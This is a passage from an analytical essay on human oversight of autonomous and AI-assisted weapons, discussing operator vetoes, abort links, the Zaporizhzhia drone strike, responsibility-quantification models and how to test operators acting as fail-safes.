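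A thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds, but people may have had much longer to consider each target, because many can work at once and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, which 63 analysts could work in one eight-hour shift. An outsider therefore can't tell from the pace alone whether the checks were careful, and would have to know how long people spent on each target, what evidence they saw and how many proposals they rejected.

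Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the American directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. They think policymakers wrongly presume that a human who makes the final decision is exercising judgement, and have neglected such software as a result.

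### Helping operators to disagree

An operator can best catch a machine's mistake with evidence the machine did not use. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed a link to someone tracking friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board found such links so poor that a battery could be "very much alone". After the war, the Army tried replacing the two people in a van with a larger command post. But adding people helps only if they bring different information or are willing to argue.

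Designers can also help the operator judge independently by letting him look at the vehicle before he sees the machine's label. If he has already decided that it is a fire engine, he may look again when the machine labels it a rocket launcher, instead of simply accepting the label. This is at best a partial remedy, because Horowitz and Kahn's participants committed to an answer before receiving advice, and many still changed it to match the advice. It also takes time, which a ship's crew under missile attack does not have.

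Explanations might also help an operator notice errors. Engineers distinguish interpretable software, whose workings a person can follow directly, from explainable software, which is too complex for that but comes with an account of its outputs. A list of criteria such as speed, altitude and a missing IFF reply is interpretable. An image classifier built by machine learning usually isn't, but a separate program can highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced its output. With the classifier that confused huskies and wolves, an operator who saw the snow highlighted would know to ignore the label.

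However, an explanation can persuade the operator without being right. It may misrepresent how the software reached its answer, or give plausible reasons for a mistake. In *Black Box Warfare*, adding explanations reduced the soldiers' aversion to the system. This is an improvement only if they became more willing to accept its good recommendations without also accepting more of its bad ones. Tests of explanations for a fail-safe actor should therefore include both good and bad recommendations and measure whether he gets better at telling them apart.

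Training should concentrate on the machine's known faults. Hawley wants crews to practise on "tough cases" and learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely. The Army had instead drilled them in routines, so they, like the software, were competent only until something unfamiliar happened. The Defense Science Board wanted simulations to include surprises for the crews.

A short course may not be enough. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with some background in AI deferred to the algorithm more often than people with almost none. The survey didn't test training, but it suggests that operators who learn just enough to feel like experts may defer too readily. Trainers also have to keep errors reasonably rare in the exercises. If half of the targets in the simulator are school buses, soldiers may learn to stop attacks far too often. When engineers change the software, they have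 to tell the trainers which faults are gone and which are new.

Finally, armies would have to protect operators who refuse to fire. Suppose a soldier doubts that an incoming object is a missile and holds fire. If he is wrong, his comrades may die and everyone will know why. If he fires and hits a friendly aircraft, he can say that he followed the system and the rules, as investigators accepted in the Tornado case. He has a strong personal reason to go along with the machine unless his superiors treat an honest mistake in holding fire at least as leniently as a mistaken shot.

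Operators should not be free to stop any attack they like, since one who vetoed them all would make the weapon useless. Commanders could judge a refusal by what the operator knew at the time and whether his doubt was reasonable, regardless of how it turned out. They should judge approvals the same way, even when the strike hit a lawful target. Otherwise an officer who approves 50 strikes an hour without looking at the evidence will seem efficient until a strike goes wrong.

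## Stopping the attack in time

An operator who has decided that the supposed rocket launcher is a fire engine still has to stop the weapon from hitting it. He must give an abort command, a link must carry it to the weapon, and the weapon must accept it and then break off, disarm or destroy itself somewhere harmless. If any of these steps fails or takes too long, his decision will not stop the attack.

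### From the command to a harmless end

An operator who supervises five drones has to give the stop command to the right one. If he has to find it on a map and confirm his choice in a menu, he may lose seconds that a separate switch for each drone would save.

For weapons that fly far from their operators, the communications link is usually the weakest step. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, and the picture the operator is reacting to is delayed by just as much. Hills and buildings can block the signal, often just as a drone dives out of the line of sight. The enemy can also jam it, and some weapons have no receiver. The link to a ship's gun is more reliable because it runs through a cable. The crew can stop the gun from firing more rounds, but they can't recall those already in the air.

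Designers can choose what a weapon does when it loses its link to the operator. A weapon that attacks unless the operator vetoes it will go ahead. One that needs a steady "continue" signal will break off, but the enemy can then protect any target with a jammer.

An abort command may reach the weapon and still have no effect. The weapon's software has to check that the command is genuine and give it priority over the attack, and it may do neither if it has crashed. For this reason, engineers fit rockets with a flight termination system, which has a receiver and usually an explosive charge that work independently of the guidance computer. A weapon could have an abort circuit that cuts power to the fuse without involving the targeting software.

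Finally, the weapon has to end up somewhere harmless. A drone with rotors can stop and hover, but one with fixed wings must keep flying and needs room to turn. Disarming the warhead prevents the explosion, but the drone may still crash into someone at full speed. Self-destruction is fairly safe high above a field, but ten metres above a market it may be as bad as the original attack. An operator who aborts late may therefore have to choose between two places where people will get hurt.

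### A time budget

Suppose a drone locks on to a vehicle from 500 metres away and would strike it unless the operator intervenes. He needs 4 seconds to notice that something is wrong, 6 to check it and 2 to act, and the link adds 1 second. These figures are illustrative, and real ones would depend on the weapon, the display and the operator.

| | Drone at 25 m/s | Drone at 70 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from lock-on to impact | 20 s | about 7 s |
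| Link delay | 1 s | 1 s |
| Noticing | 4 s | 4 s |
| Checking | 6 s | 6 s |
| Acting | 2 s | 2 s |
| Time left over | 7 s | about 6 s too late |

The operator can stop the slower drone but not the faster one, which hits the vehicle while he is still checking. Even if he noticed the error instantly, he would need 9 seconds to stop the attack and would have only 7. The faster drone would have to lock on from at least 910 metres away to give him the full 13 seconds.

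The table also leaves out the time the drone needs to turn away. If it can accelerate sideways at 1 g, it takes about 2.5 seconds to move 30 metres off its path (½ × 9.8 × 2.5² ≈ 31). The faster drone covers 175 metres in that time. For the slower one, the turn reduces the margin from 7 seconds to 4.5. If the operator is busy with a six-second check of another drone when the slower one locks on, he will be too late to stop that one as well.

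An operator who picked the target himself has already done most of the checking and only has to notice what has changed. He could manage with less time, provided he can still see the target area and has a working link to the weapon.

### Last-stage autonomy in Ukraine

The Russian and Ukrainian armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. Both sides now routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. An operator finds and designates a target, then software takes over for the final seconds and keeps tracking it even after jamming has cut the link.

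Such a drone isn't an autonomous weapon, but once the link is gone, the operator can't call off the attack. In the slower example above, he would lose control for 20 seconds at most, so the scene has much less time to change than during a Harpy's nine-hour search. But a family car can pull up beside the truck in that time. The software may also start following a similar vehicle that passes in front of the truck, and the drone would then strike a vehicle nobody chose as a target.

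Ukraine's defence ministry wants to spread this technology as widely as possible. In September 2026 it announced that AI-guided hits had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a report by the news site Censor.NET. The ministry did not give the number of hits, so the increase may have started from a small number. It also said that Ukrainian units use more than 70 types of system with AI or machine vision against enemy targets. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) adds that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones and that the state's online marketplace for military technology offers 46 AI products, including modules for target recognition and automatic guidance.

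The announcement accompanied a test that the ministry ran with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. Seven companies entered rotor drones that could carry at least two kilograms. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

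Two hits in three is a lenient standard, because a guidance module that hit its target only half the time would have an even chance of passing. More importantly for an operator acting as a fail-safe, the published criteria cover only hits. A company did not have to show that the pilot could call the drone off after lock-on, or that a drone that missed would come down harmlessly.

The ministry says that "the decision to use it is made by a human". This could mean that a human chooses each target, or only that a human decides when to switch on the guidance. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that military units will decide whether to use the function on particular missions, which leaves both readings possible. The same article is clearer about Ukraine's interceptor drones, which pursue only a target that an operator has locked on to.

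Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing *New Scientist*, reports a manufacturer's claim that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. In Areej's account of what seems to be the same event, the drones attacked on their own after losing contact. An abort link might have helped if the drones lost contact by accident, but not if their users had sent them to attack unsupervised. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that Ukraine is also testing such systems in Russian-annexed Crimea.

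### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia without transmitting any radio signals. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One missed the station and blew up against the wall of a block of flats, close to where people had taken cover. The explosion fatally injured Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting.

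This is the account in the *New York Times* investigation of 24 August 2026, as Hindustan Times and Meduza relay it. The first official reports differed. In prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, the head of the regional administration said that the drone had struck the grounds of the station and damaged cars there, killing two people and injuring nine, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll was lower because the third victim died later. The difference over where the drone hit matters because only the later account has it missing its target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) supports the later account, reporting that the drone failed to get round a nearby building.

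The best evidence about how the drones worked comes from two unexploded drones of the same kind that Ukrainian officials showed to *New York Times* reporters. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed device was its product, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*.

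The contents of the drone that killed the three civilians are less certain. The Czech public broadcaster ČT24 says that Ukrainians recovered it in unexpectedly good condition and analysed it. Meduza reports that officials described the computer inside it, but notes that its wreckage does not appear in the *New York Times* article. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the officials' account of that drone.

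The claim that software chose the target is an inference. As Rzeczpospolita notes, a drone without an antenna could have followed a preprogrammed route to a fixed point. The evidence for autonomy comes from the drone's computer, which the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian specialists say they found terrain images for navigation and code showing that the software had learned to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. If they are right, the drone was able to select a target. The code alone doesn't show which object it selected on 6 July, so the propane tanks are only the most likely candidate.

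Some reports claim more than this evidence supports. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that if the findings are confirmed, the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. ČT24 broadened this to the first case of AI in a drone killing people, which would be wrong if the manufacturer's claim about Bakhmut is true.

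### Would an abort link have saved anyone?

An abort link would have helped only if someone had been watching, had wanted to stop the attack and had been able to do so in time. The operators had sent the drone to the petrol station on purpose, so they had no obvious reason to call it off when it arrived.

Russia also seems to have attacked petrol stations as a matter of policy. Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 6, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026) quotes the governor of the Sumy region, who counted 13 attacks on petrol stations there in June 2026 and said that Russia was trying to disrupt logistics and fuel supplies to communities. Rzeczpospolita cites local services as saying that the drones' targets in Zaporizhzhia included petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. A petrol station can be a lawful target if it supplies an army, but the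 reports don't establish that this one did. If it didn't, the main fault lay in the order to attack it, and an operator who shared the aim of that order would not have corrected the fault.

The miss is different, because nobody seems to have intended the drone to hit an apartment building. A pilot with live video might have seen the wall, but probably only a second or two before impact, when there may have been no safe place to send the drone. If he could still steer, he would presumably have flown around the building and into the propane tanks. That could have saved the people by the wall but killed others at the station, perhaps in greater numbers.

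An automatic safeguard would have had a better chance. If the warhead had armed itself only on a clear final approach to the selected target, and disarmed when the drone strayed from its path, the drone might have hit the wall without exploding. The impact could still have hurt someone, but there would have been no shrapnel. But designers will only build in such a safeguard if they care about what happens when the drone misses.

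The strike is therefore weak evidence that autonomous weapons need a fail-safe actor. It better supports the need for an accountability attractor, since people chose a city petrol station as the destination and sent a weapon they could not recall.

### Timers, self-deactivation and lost links

When no operator can intervene, designers can make a weapon stop by itself. The simplest mechanism is a timer that ends the mission after, say, 20 minutes. Like a limit on the area the weapon may enter, a timer keeps it from searching with outdated information. But if the weapon misidentifies a bus in the third minute, it will hit the bus long before the timer runs out.

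Landmines show how reliable such mechanisms can be made. A self-destructing mine blows itself up after a set period, while a self-deactivating mine stops working when a component it needs, such as a battery, runs out. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted failure limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and with self-deactivation as a backup, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as mines after 120 days.

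Self-deactivation is the more dependable of the two because a battery runs down without any mechanism having to work. A drone whose battery runs out, however, falls from the sky, and it is safe only if its fuse also depends on that battery.

Armies also want weapons to self-destruct so that the enemy can't study captured ones. The Russian drones that failed to explode in Zaporizhzhia gave investigators most of their evidence about how the attack worked. A reliable self-destruct charge would have spared bomb disposal teams some dangerous work, but it might also have destroyed the only proof that software was selecting targets.

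A weapon can also return to base, land or disarm when it loses its link. This would keep it from attacking when nobody can stop it, but would defeat the purpose of last-stage autonomy. If jamming cut the link to 60 of 100 drones during the final approach, disarming those drones would spare 60 targets, most of which might be tanks.

A better rule would depend on when the link fails. If it fails before a human has designated a target, the drone returns or disarms. If it fails afterwards, the drone may continue for the few seconds it needs to reach that target, but it disarms if it loses the target rather than looking for another. Armies could then keep most of the benefit of last-stage autonomy, while drones like those reported at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia would not attack at all. The rule would not protect a family that arrives in the last few seconds. It also depends on the drone detecting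 that it has lost its target, and software that has switched from tracking a truck to tracking a bus may not detect this.

### The military objection

Armies have three reasons to dislike abort links: the enemy may jam them, use them to locate the operator, or hijack them.

Of the reasons not to rely on an operator to stop an attack, jamming is the one commanders in Ukraine feel most directly. In a *Foreign Affairs* article quoted in La Tercera's *Guerra autónoma*, the former CIA director David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan argue that electronic warfare and air defences have pushed both sides towards autonomy, and that no commander can count on continuous human control. They are probably right, but a link that sometimes fails can still be worth having. If jamming blocks half of the abort commands, the other half still get through. Jamming is a decisive objection only to a weapon that has to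 stop whenever it loses contact.

Some links are much harder to jam than others. Hindustan Times reports that Russia has used large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect, and has increasingly used mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. The operator of a fibre-optic drone can in principle intervene until impact. But the drone has to carry the cable, which limits its range, and the cable can snap.

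The risk of giving away the operator's position is harder to avoid. As Hindustan Times points out, a drone without a control link does not reveal where its operator is. An operator could reduce the risk by transmitting only a short abort command, from an antenna some distance away. The drone would not have to transmit anything, but the operator would then receive no video from it. An abort link that is hard to detect is therefore of little use to an operator who has no other source of information.

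Hijacking would be the worst outcome, because an enemy who controlled the link might turn the weapon against its owners. Designers can limit the damage by making the weapon accept only a stop command from outside after launch. Someone who forged that command could cause false aborts but could not choose a new target. Each weapon should also have its own secret key. The computer that investigators reportedly read in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. If every drone in a fleet had carried the same abort code in such a computer, an enemy who captured one drone could have stopped them all.

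Cost is a smaller obstacle. A drone with last-stage autonomy already has a radio, because its operator needs one to designate the target, so an abort function may require little more than software and testing. A drone built without antennas would need extra equipment, and that expense matters more for very cheap weapons. But the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a target-lock module for as little as $150, which it says adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone. Armies willing to pay this much for more hits could presumably also afford a way to abort an attack.

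None of these measures makes a link dependable over a heavily jammed front. A commander who launches a weapon there has to assume that she may not be able to stop it, and a drone that would be acceptable with a working link may be unacceptable without one.

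## How much protection the operator adds

To prevent a mistaken attack, an operator with a veto has to notice that something is wrong, conclude that the attack is a mistake and give the stop command in time, and then the command has to work. His chance of success is the product of the chances of these four steps:

P(stopped) = P(notices) × P(judges it wrong | notices) × P(acts in time | judges it wrong) × P(command works | acts in time)

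The vertical bar means "given that", so each chance counts only the cases in which all the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose, for illustration, that the four chances are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.95. Their product is about 0.36. If 20 of the weapon's 1,000 attacks are mistakes, the operator stops only about 7 of them, even though each step is more likely to succeed than fail.

The calculation also shows which improvements are worth making. If an earlier warning raised the operator's chance of acting in time from 0.6 to 0.9, he would stop about 11 mistakes instead of 7. Without a link he could stop none, however alert he was, but making the existing link perfectly reliable would increase the original 7 by less than 0.5, because it already works 95 per cent of the time.

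Testers can't measure each step separately and multiply the results. Suppose an operator notices half of all errors and, in another test, correctly judges half of those that testers point out to him. Multiplying gives 25 per cent. But if he fails at both steps on the same smoky days and succeeds at both on the same clear ones, he will get through both half the time. A separate test of his speed can overestimate the protection he adds if the clock starts when the tester points out the error, because in battle he may have spent most of the available time noticing it.

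Armies could estimate part of the chain from their own records. *SecODD* (2026) proposes this for automated cyber defence, defining an "intervention probability" as the chance that a qualified person overrides the system within a time limit. The estimate uses records of when people acknowledged alerts, how often the override channel was available, and whether someone was on call. Such records would show whether an operator could have stopped a weapon, but not whether he would have stopped it for the right reasons.

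### The price in false aborts

An operator who can stop mistaken attacks can also stop correct ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says oversight should reduce both the risks from the AI and the risks that human intervention introduces.

If the operator in the example aborts 5 per cent of the 980 correct attacks, or 49, only 7 of his 56 interventions are justified.

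| In 1,000 attacks, 20 of them mistaken | Mistaken attacks that go through | Correct attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No operator, or no working link | 20 | 0 |
| Operator acts in time 60% of the time | 13 | 49 |
| Operator acts in time 90% of the time | 9 | about 74 |

The last row assumes that extra time helps the operator complete false aborts as often as justified ones. With that time, he stops some attacks because of unfounded doubts that would otherwise have come too late.

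A commander therefore gives up seven correct attacks for every mistake the operator prevents. If the targets are parked radars, losing 49 attacks is a small sacrifice for sparing seven school buses, but if they are incoming shells, 49 more shells get through. The number of correct attacks lost per prevented mistake also rises as the weapon improves. If the weapon makes only 2 mistakes in 1,000 attacks, the same operator prevents fewer than one and still loses 50 correct attacks.

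In the original example, the operator would have to abort fewer than 0.7 per cent of the correct attacks to be right more often than wrong when he aborts. Telling him to be more careful won't achieve this, because a more suspicious operator stops more correct attacks as well as more mistaken ones. He needs better evidence, such as footage from a second camera, to tell the two apart.

These numbers help explain why armies resist giving operators a veto and why operators feel pressure not to use one. If an operator spares a fire engine, there may be nothing to show that he was right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not hurt anyone's career under a "throughput metric", a measure of how many cases someone gets through. An army that ranks crews by completed attacks penalizes operators who call attacks off.

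Fear of blame may add to the pressure on the operator. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier study in which participants read about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but endanger a child. They held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. The scenario was fictional, but an operator who expects his superiors to react the same way has a reason to let a doubtful attack proceed.

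### The responsibility quantification model

The chain calculation needs test results. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) instead estimates the operator's influence from his abilities and the machine's. Douer and Meyer call this influence "causal responsibility", meaning his actual contribution to the outcome, not whether he deserves blame.

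In their example, a weapon labels each object it detects as a target or not a target. The operator sees the label, adds information of his own and makes the final decision. The model has four inputs:

- how common targets are among the objects
- how well the machine can tell targets from other objects
- how well the human can
- how costly the different mistakes are compared with the benefits of being right

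Sensitivity is an observer's ability to tell targets from other objects. If the observer's readings for the two kinds of object follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is the distance between the curves' averages, measured in standard deviations. An observer with higher sensitivity confuses a bus with a troop carrier less often.

The human's share of the outcome is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

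where Z is whether the weapon attacks, Y is the machine's label, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has none. The formula gives the fraction of the uncertainty about whether the weapon will attack that remains once the label is known. If the operator always follows the label, nothing remains and his share is 0. If the label is no help in predicting what he will do, his share is 1.

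The operator's share is a different measure from the percentage of labels he overrules. If the machine labels half of all objects as targets, and he overrules 10 per cent of the target labels and 10 per cent of the non-target labels, his share is 47 per cent.

In Douer and Meyer's calculations, a rational operator's share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as he is, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive, because he has little reason to overrule it often. If the two are equally sensitive, his share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are good and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor. Even when the machine is much better, his share can rise to 40 or 50 per cent if he and the designers disagree sharply about how serious different mistakes are. For example, an operator who cares far more about civilian deaths than the designers did has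 good reason to distrust the machine's labels.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their assumptions mostly favour the operator, who is rational, knows how good the machine is and observes something different from what the machine observes. The model also ignores time, which is why approval and veto can give him the same share. An operator with two seconds to veto a shot would have less influence than the formula suggests.

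The formula measures how much the operator changes, regardless of whether he changes it for the better, so an operator with a small share may still give a lot of protection. Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets and 2 per cent of its labels of each kind are wrong. An operator who corrected every error and made none of his own would have a share of only 14 per cent, while one who ignored the labels and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 per cent.

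A single figure for sensitivity also doesn't show how well an operator catches the bizarre mistakes that Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about most. A soldier who is much worse than the software at telling distant vehicles apart looks like a poor check on it, even if he would catch every bizarre mistake it made.

### Testing the model on people

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of 60 students. The students played factory inspectors who had to reject defective items, which tended to be longer than good ones. For each item, they saw a rectangle representing it and a red or green light from a classifier. Some students had an easy task because good and defective items differed clearly in length, while others had a hard one. Every student worked with both a good classifier, right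 87 per cent of the time, and a poor one, right 69 per cent of the time.

| Student's task | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% |

The students with the hard task and the good classifier should almost always have followed the light, but they overestimated their own judgement and did worse than if they had ignored the rectangles. A weapon operator who did the same would be worse than no operator. A second experiment, with 30 students, gave nearly the same result, with a measured share of 43 per cent.

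Across the six conditions of the two experiments, predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98. But a correlation can be high even when some predictions are far off, as long as the measured shares rise and fall with the predicted ones. The model is therefore better at ranking arrangements than at predicting the operator's share in any one of them. The students also had 30 seconds for each rectangle, and no lives were at stake.

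In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) had one person do a similar task while another watched. Those doing the task behaved as predicted, but the observers took too little account of what the system could do when they judged the other person's contribution. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may likewise blame users who were right to trust a system.

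*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two further measures for investigating accidents. The first estimates how much the operator's own information, as opposed to the machine's, shaped what he ought to have believed. The second compares the expected value of his action with that of the best action available, given what he knew. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would presumably score low on the first, because nearly all their evidence came through the system. Their score on the second would depend on how likely it seemed that the target was a real missile and how much they stood to lose by waiting.

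The original formula also assumes that the operator's performance stays stable, so Douer and Meyer caution against applying it while he is learning or getting tired. For a long watch, an army would have to calculate his share separately for the first hour and the tenth.

### Adding up a control score

A state could also rate its control over a weapon by adding up marks for different features. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to cyber weapons that choose their own targets and actions. It gives marks from 0 to 1 for five features: the state's understanding of the weapon (weighted 0.25), its ability to predict what the weapon will do (0.25), its ability to override the weapon (0.30), the time it has to intervene (0.10) and its ability to audit the weapon's decisions afterwards (0.10). The weighted total is the weapon's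 score for meaningful human control.

They compare the total with a pass mark that depends on the target:

pass mark = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking of the possible targets really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. The paper sets R at 15, which puts the pass mark at 0.875 when π is 0.85, and at 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. The paper acknowledges that no court has adopted this ratio.

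Good marks elsewhere can make up for a missing override. A weapon that nobody can stop, but that is otherwise perfect, scores 0.70. This fails when π is 0.85 but passes when π is below 0.60, which includes some targets that are more likely civilian than not. The low weight for time is even more troubling. If the state gets full marks for everything else, including the abort button, but its operators never have time to intervene, the weapon still scores 0.90 and passes the 0.875 threshold.

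Nayak and colleagues show that a weapon with 0.60 for override and perfect marks elsewhere scores 0.88, just above the pass mark. To prevent a good audit trail from compensating for a missing abort button, they also require each mark to reach its own minimum. The minimum is about 0.93 for override, based on the rule of proportionality, and π for the others, based on the rule of distinction.

However, their draft treaty text omits the minimums. It would hold a state responsible for harm its weapon causes unless the state shows that the total exceeded the pass mark and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. A state could meet the first condition with a weapon it had no time to stop.

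The scores are also uncertain. Nayak and colleagues give NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017, 0.29 for override, although they report that it had no built-in abort. A weapon with no way to abort should score 0 on their scale. All 11 real operations they rate score 0.66 or less. Their only passing example, a hypothetical defensive system, scores 0.91, but it scored only 0.80 to 0.82 when three instances of a language model independently applied the same scale. Nayak and colleagues describe the weights as illustrative.

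For the fail-safe role, multiplying the values for each step makes more sense than adding them. An operator needs every step in the chain, so a zero for any step should make the result zero.

### How to test a fail-safe actor

A realistic test would hide known errors among correct identifications and record how the crew responds to each. Testers might label a bus as a troop carrier, or let a family walk up to a target after the weapon has locked on. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol from science education, similarly introduces one known error into a verified answer. It also compares results under neutral instructions with those under an explicit instruction to check for errors. The same comparison would show how much a weapon crew's performance depends on knowing it is being tested.

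The rest of the exercise should resemble the real job, with the crew supervising as many weapons as they would in battle, for the same length of time, while superiors ask for results. Testers should delay some commands and block others, as jamming would. They should also count false aborts as carefully as missed errors, because a crew could otherwise get a perfect score by stopping everything.

Testing only the equipment can give a misleadingly good result. In a robot experiment in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), an approval mechanism blocked every high-risk request that lacked human approval. But a random signal stood in for the human, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not whether a person would give approval at the right time. Similarly, demonstrating that a drone obeys an abort command tests only what happens after an operator has decided to abort.

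Test results also depend on who the operators are. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that experienced operators gave a robot more time to solve its own problems and stepped in when they saw inefficiency or failure. Waiting may help when a robot is stuck against a wall, but with a weapon it uses up the time available to abort. An army should therefore test the crews who will do the job rather than engineers or students.

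Afterwards, testers could ask the operators why they acted as they did. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) proposes questions about whether operators in military teams with AI felt free and able to decide, and responsible for the decision. If an operator saw that the vehicle was a bus but thought he had no authority to stop the attack, a better camera would not help.

Such a test would have to be large. If a crew stops 7 of 20 planted errors, the true share it would stop could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 59 per cent. With 200 errors, testers could narrow the range to roughly 7 points either side of the result. But if errors made up 2 per cent of attacks, as in the example above, they would have to simulate 10,000 attacks. They could save time by planting errors more often, but the crew would then be more suspicious than in a real war.

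It is unclear whether any military has published a test of this kind. In the US Army's 2006 test of the Patriot, which Hawley described, crews shot at simulated friendly aircraft far too often. The criteria Ukraine published for its September 2026 drone trial covered only hits. Armies have a good reason to keep the details secret, since an enemy could use a list of the errors that crews missed to work out how to deceive them. But armies could publish how many planted errors their crews stopped and how many correct attacks they aborted, without describing individual cases.

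## Choosing between approval, veto and limits set before launch

Amoroso and Tamburrini want the degree of human control to depend on the weapon, its task and its surroundings, because a single rule for all weapons would be either too strict or too lax. A ship could not defend itself against a salvo of missiles if a human had to approve every shot. But a rule that accepted a veto as enough for every weapon would let armies send fast weapons into cities under operators with no time to veto an attack.

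### Five levels and a default rule

They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which the machine does more and the human less as the number rises:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, but a human supervises it and can abort the attack.
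5. A program selects and attacks targets in line with goals that humans set at the planning or activation stage, without further human involvement.

Level 3 is approval and level 4 is a veto. At level 5, people can control the weapon only through the limits they set before launch.

By default, every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions that allow level 3 or 4 for particular weapons and uses. A state that wanted an exception would notify the others, write it as a precise rule and give its legal and ethical reasons.

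This default restricts even some weapons that are not autonomous by the usual definition. A drone that finds a tank and waits for a human to approve the strike operates at level 3, so armies could not use it until states had agreed on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this strictness because such weapons are hard to predict, and they think caution should prevail where states have not reached agreement. Countries that depend on rocket defences would presumably insist on exceptions before signing any agreement.

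It is less clear why the line should fall between levels 2 and 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini give no evidence that people choose targets more carefully than they approve them. Choosing among several targets may force an operator to compare them, whereas approving one only requires him to say yes, but an operator who always picks the first target on the list exercises no more judgement than one who approves everything.

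The scale also measures who selects the target, which is different from whether anyone can stop the attack. Most fire-and-forget missiles lock on to a target that a human has picked, so they count as level 1 even if nobody can recall them. The same goes for Ukrainian drones that finish an attack by themselves after jamming has cut the link. A weapon can therefore have the highest level of control but no fail-safe actor during its final approach, though this matters less when the approach lasts only seconds.

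### Four weapons under the bridge rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini call their exceptions "bridge rules", because they connect general principles to particular weapons. Each is an if-then statement, and the "if" part covers three things:

- What the weapon does: whether it attacks or defends, whether humans planned the target or the weapon finds it during the mission, and whether it strikes people, crewed vehicles or uncrewed objects.
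- Where it operates: how quickly conditions change, and whether there are civilians, friendly troops or hostile autonomous machines nearby.
- How it works: what its sensors and software can do, and whether it loiters, learns or coordinates with other weapons, all of which make it harder to predict.

The "then" part specifies the level of control. In their example, if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, then a human must supervise it and be able to override it.

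| Weapon | What | Where | How | Control required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, Iron Dome | Defends against missiles, rockets and shells | Sea or monitored airspace | Fires at whatever matches a narrow profile | Veto (level 4) |
| Super aEgis II | Fires at people | Border strip without civilians | Stationary gun | Approval (level 3) |
| Harpy | Attacks radars it finds while searching | Enemy territory | Loiters for hours | Human selection (level 1 or 2) |
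| Swarm that searches for targets | Depends on the mission | Depends on the mission | Drones coordinate with one another | Human selection (level 1 or 2) |

Amoroso and Tamburrini explicitly discuss the defensive systems and the sentry gun. The entries for the Harpy and the swarm follow from their view that loitering and swarming call for higher levels of control.

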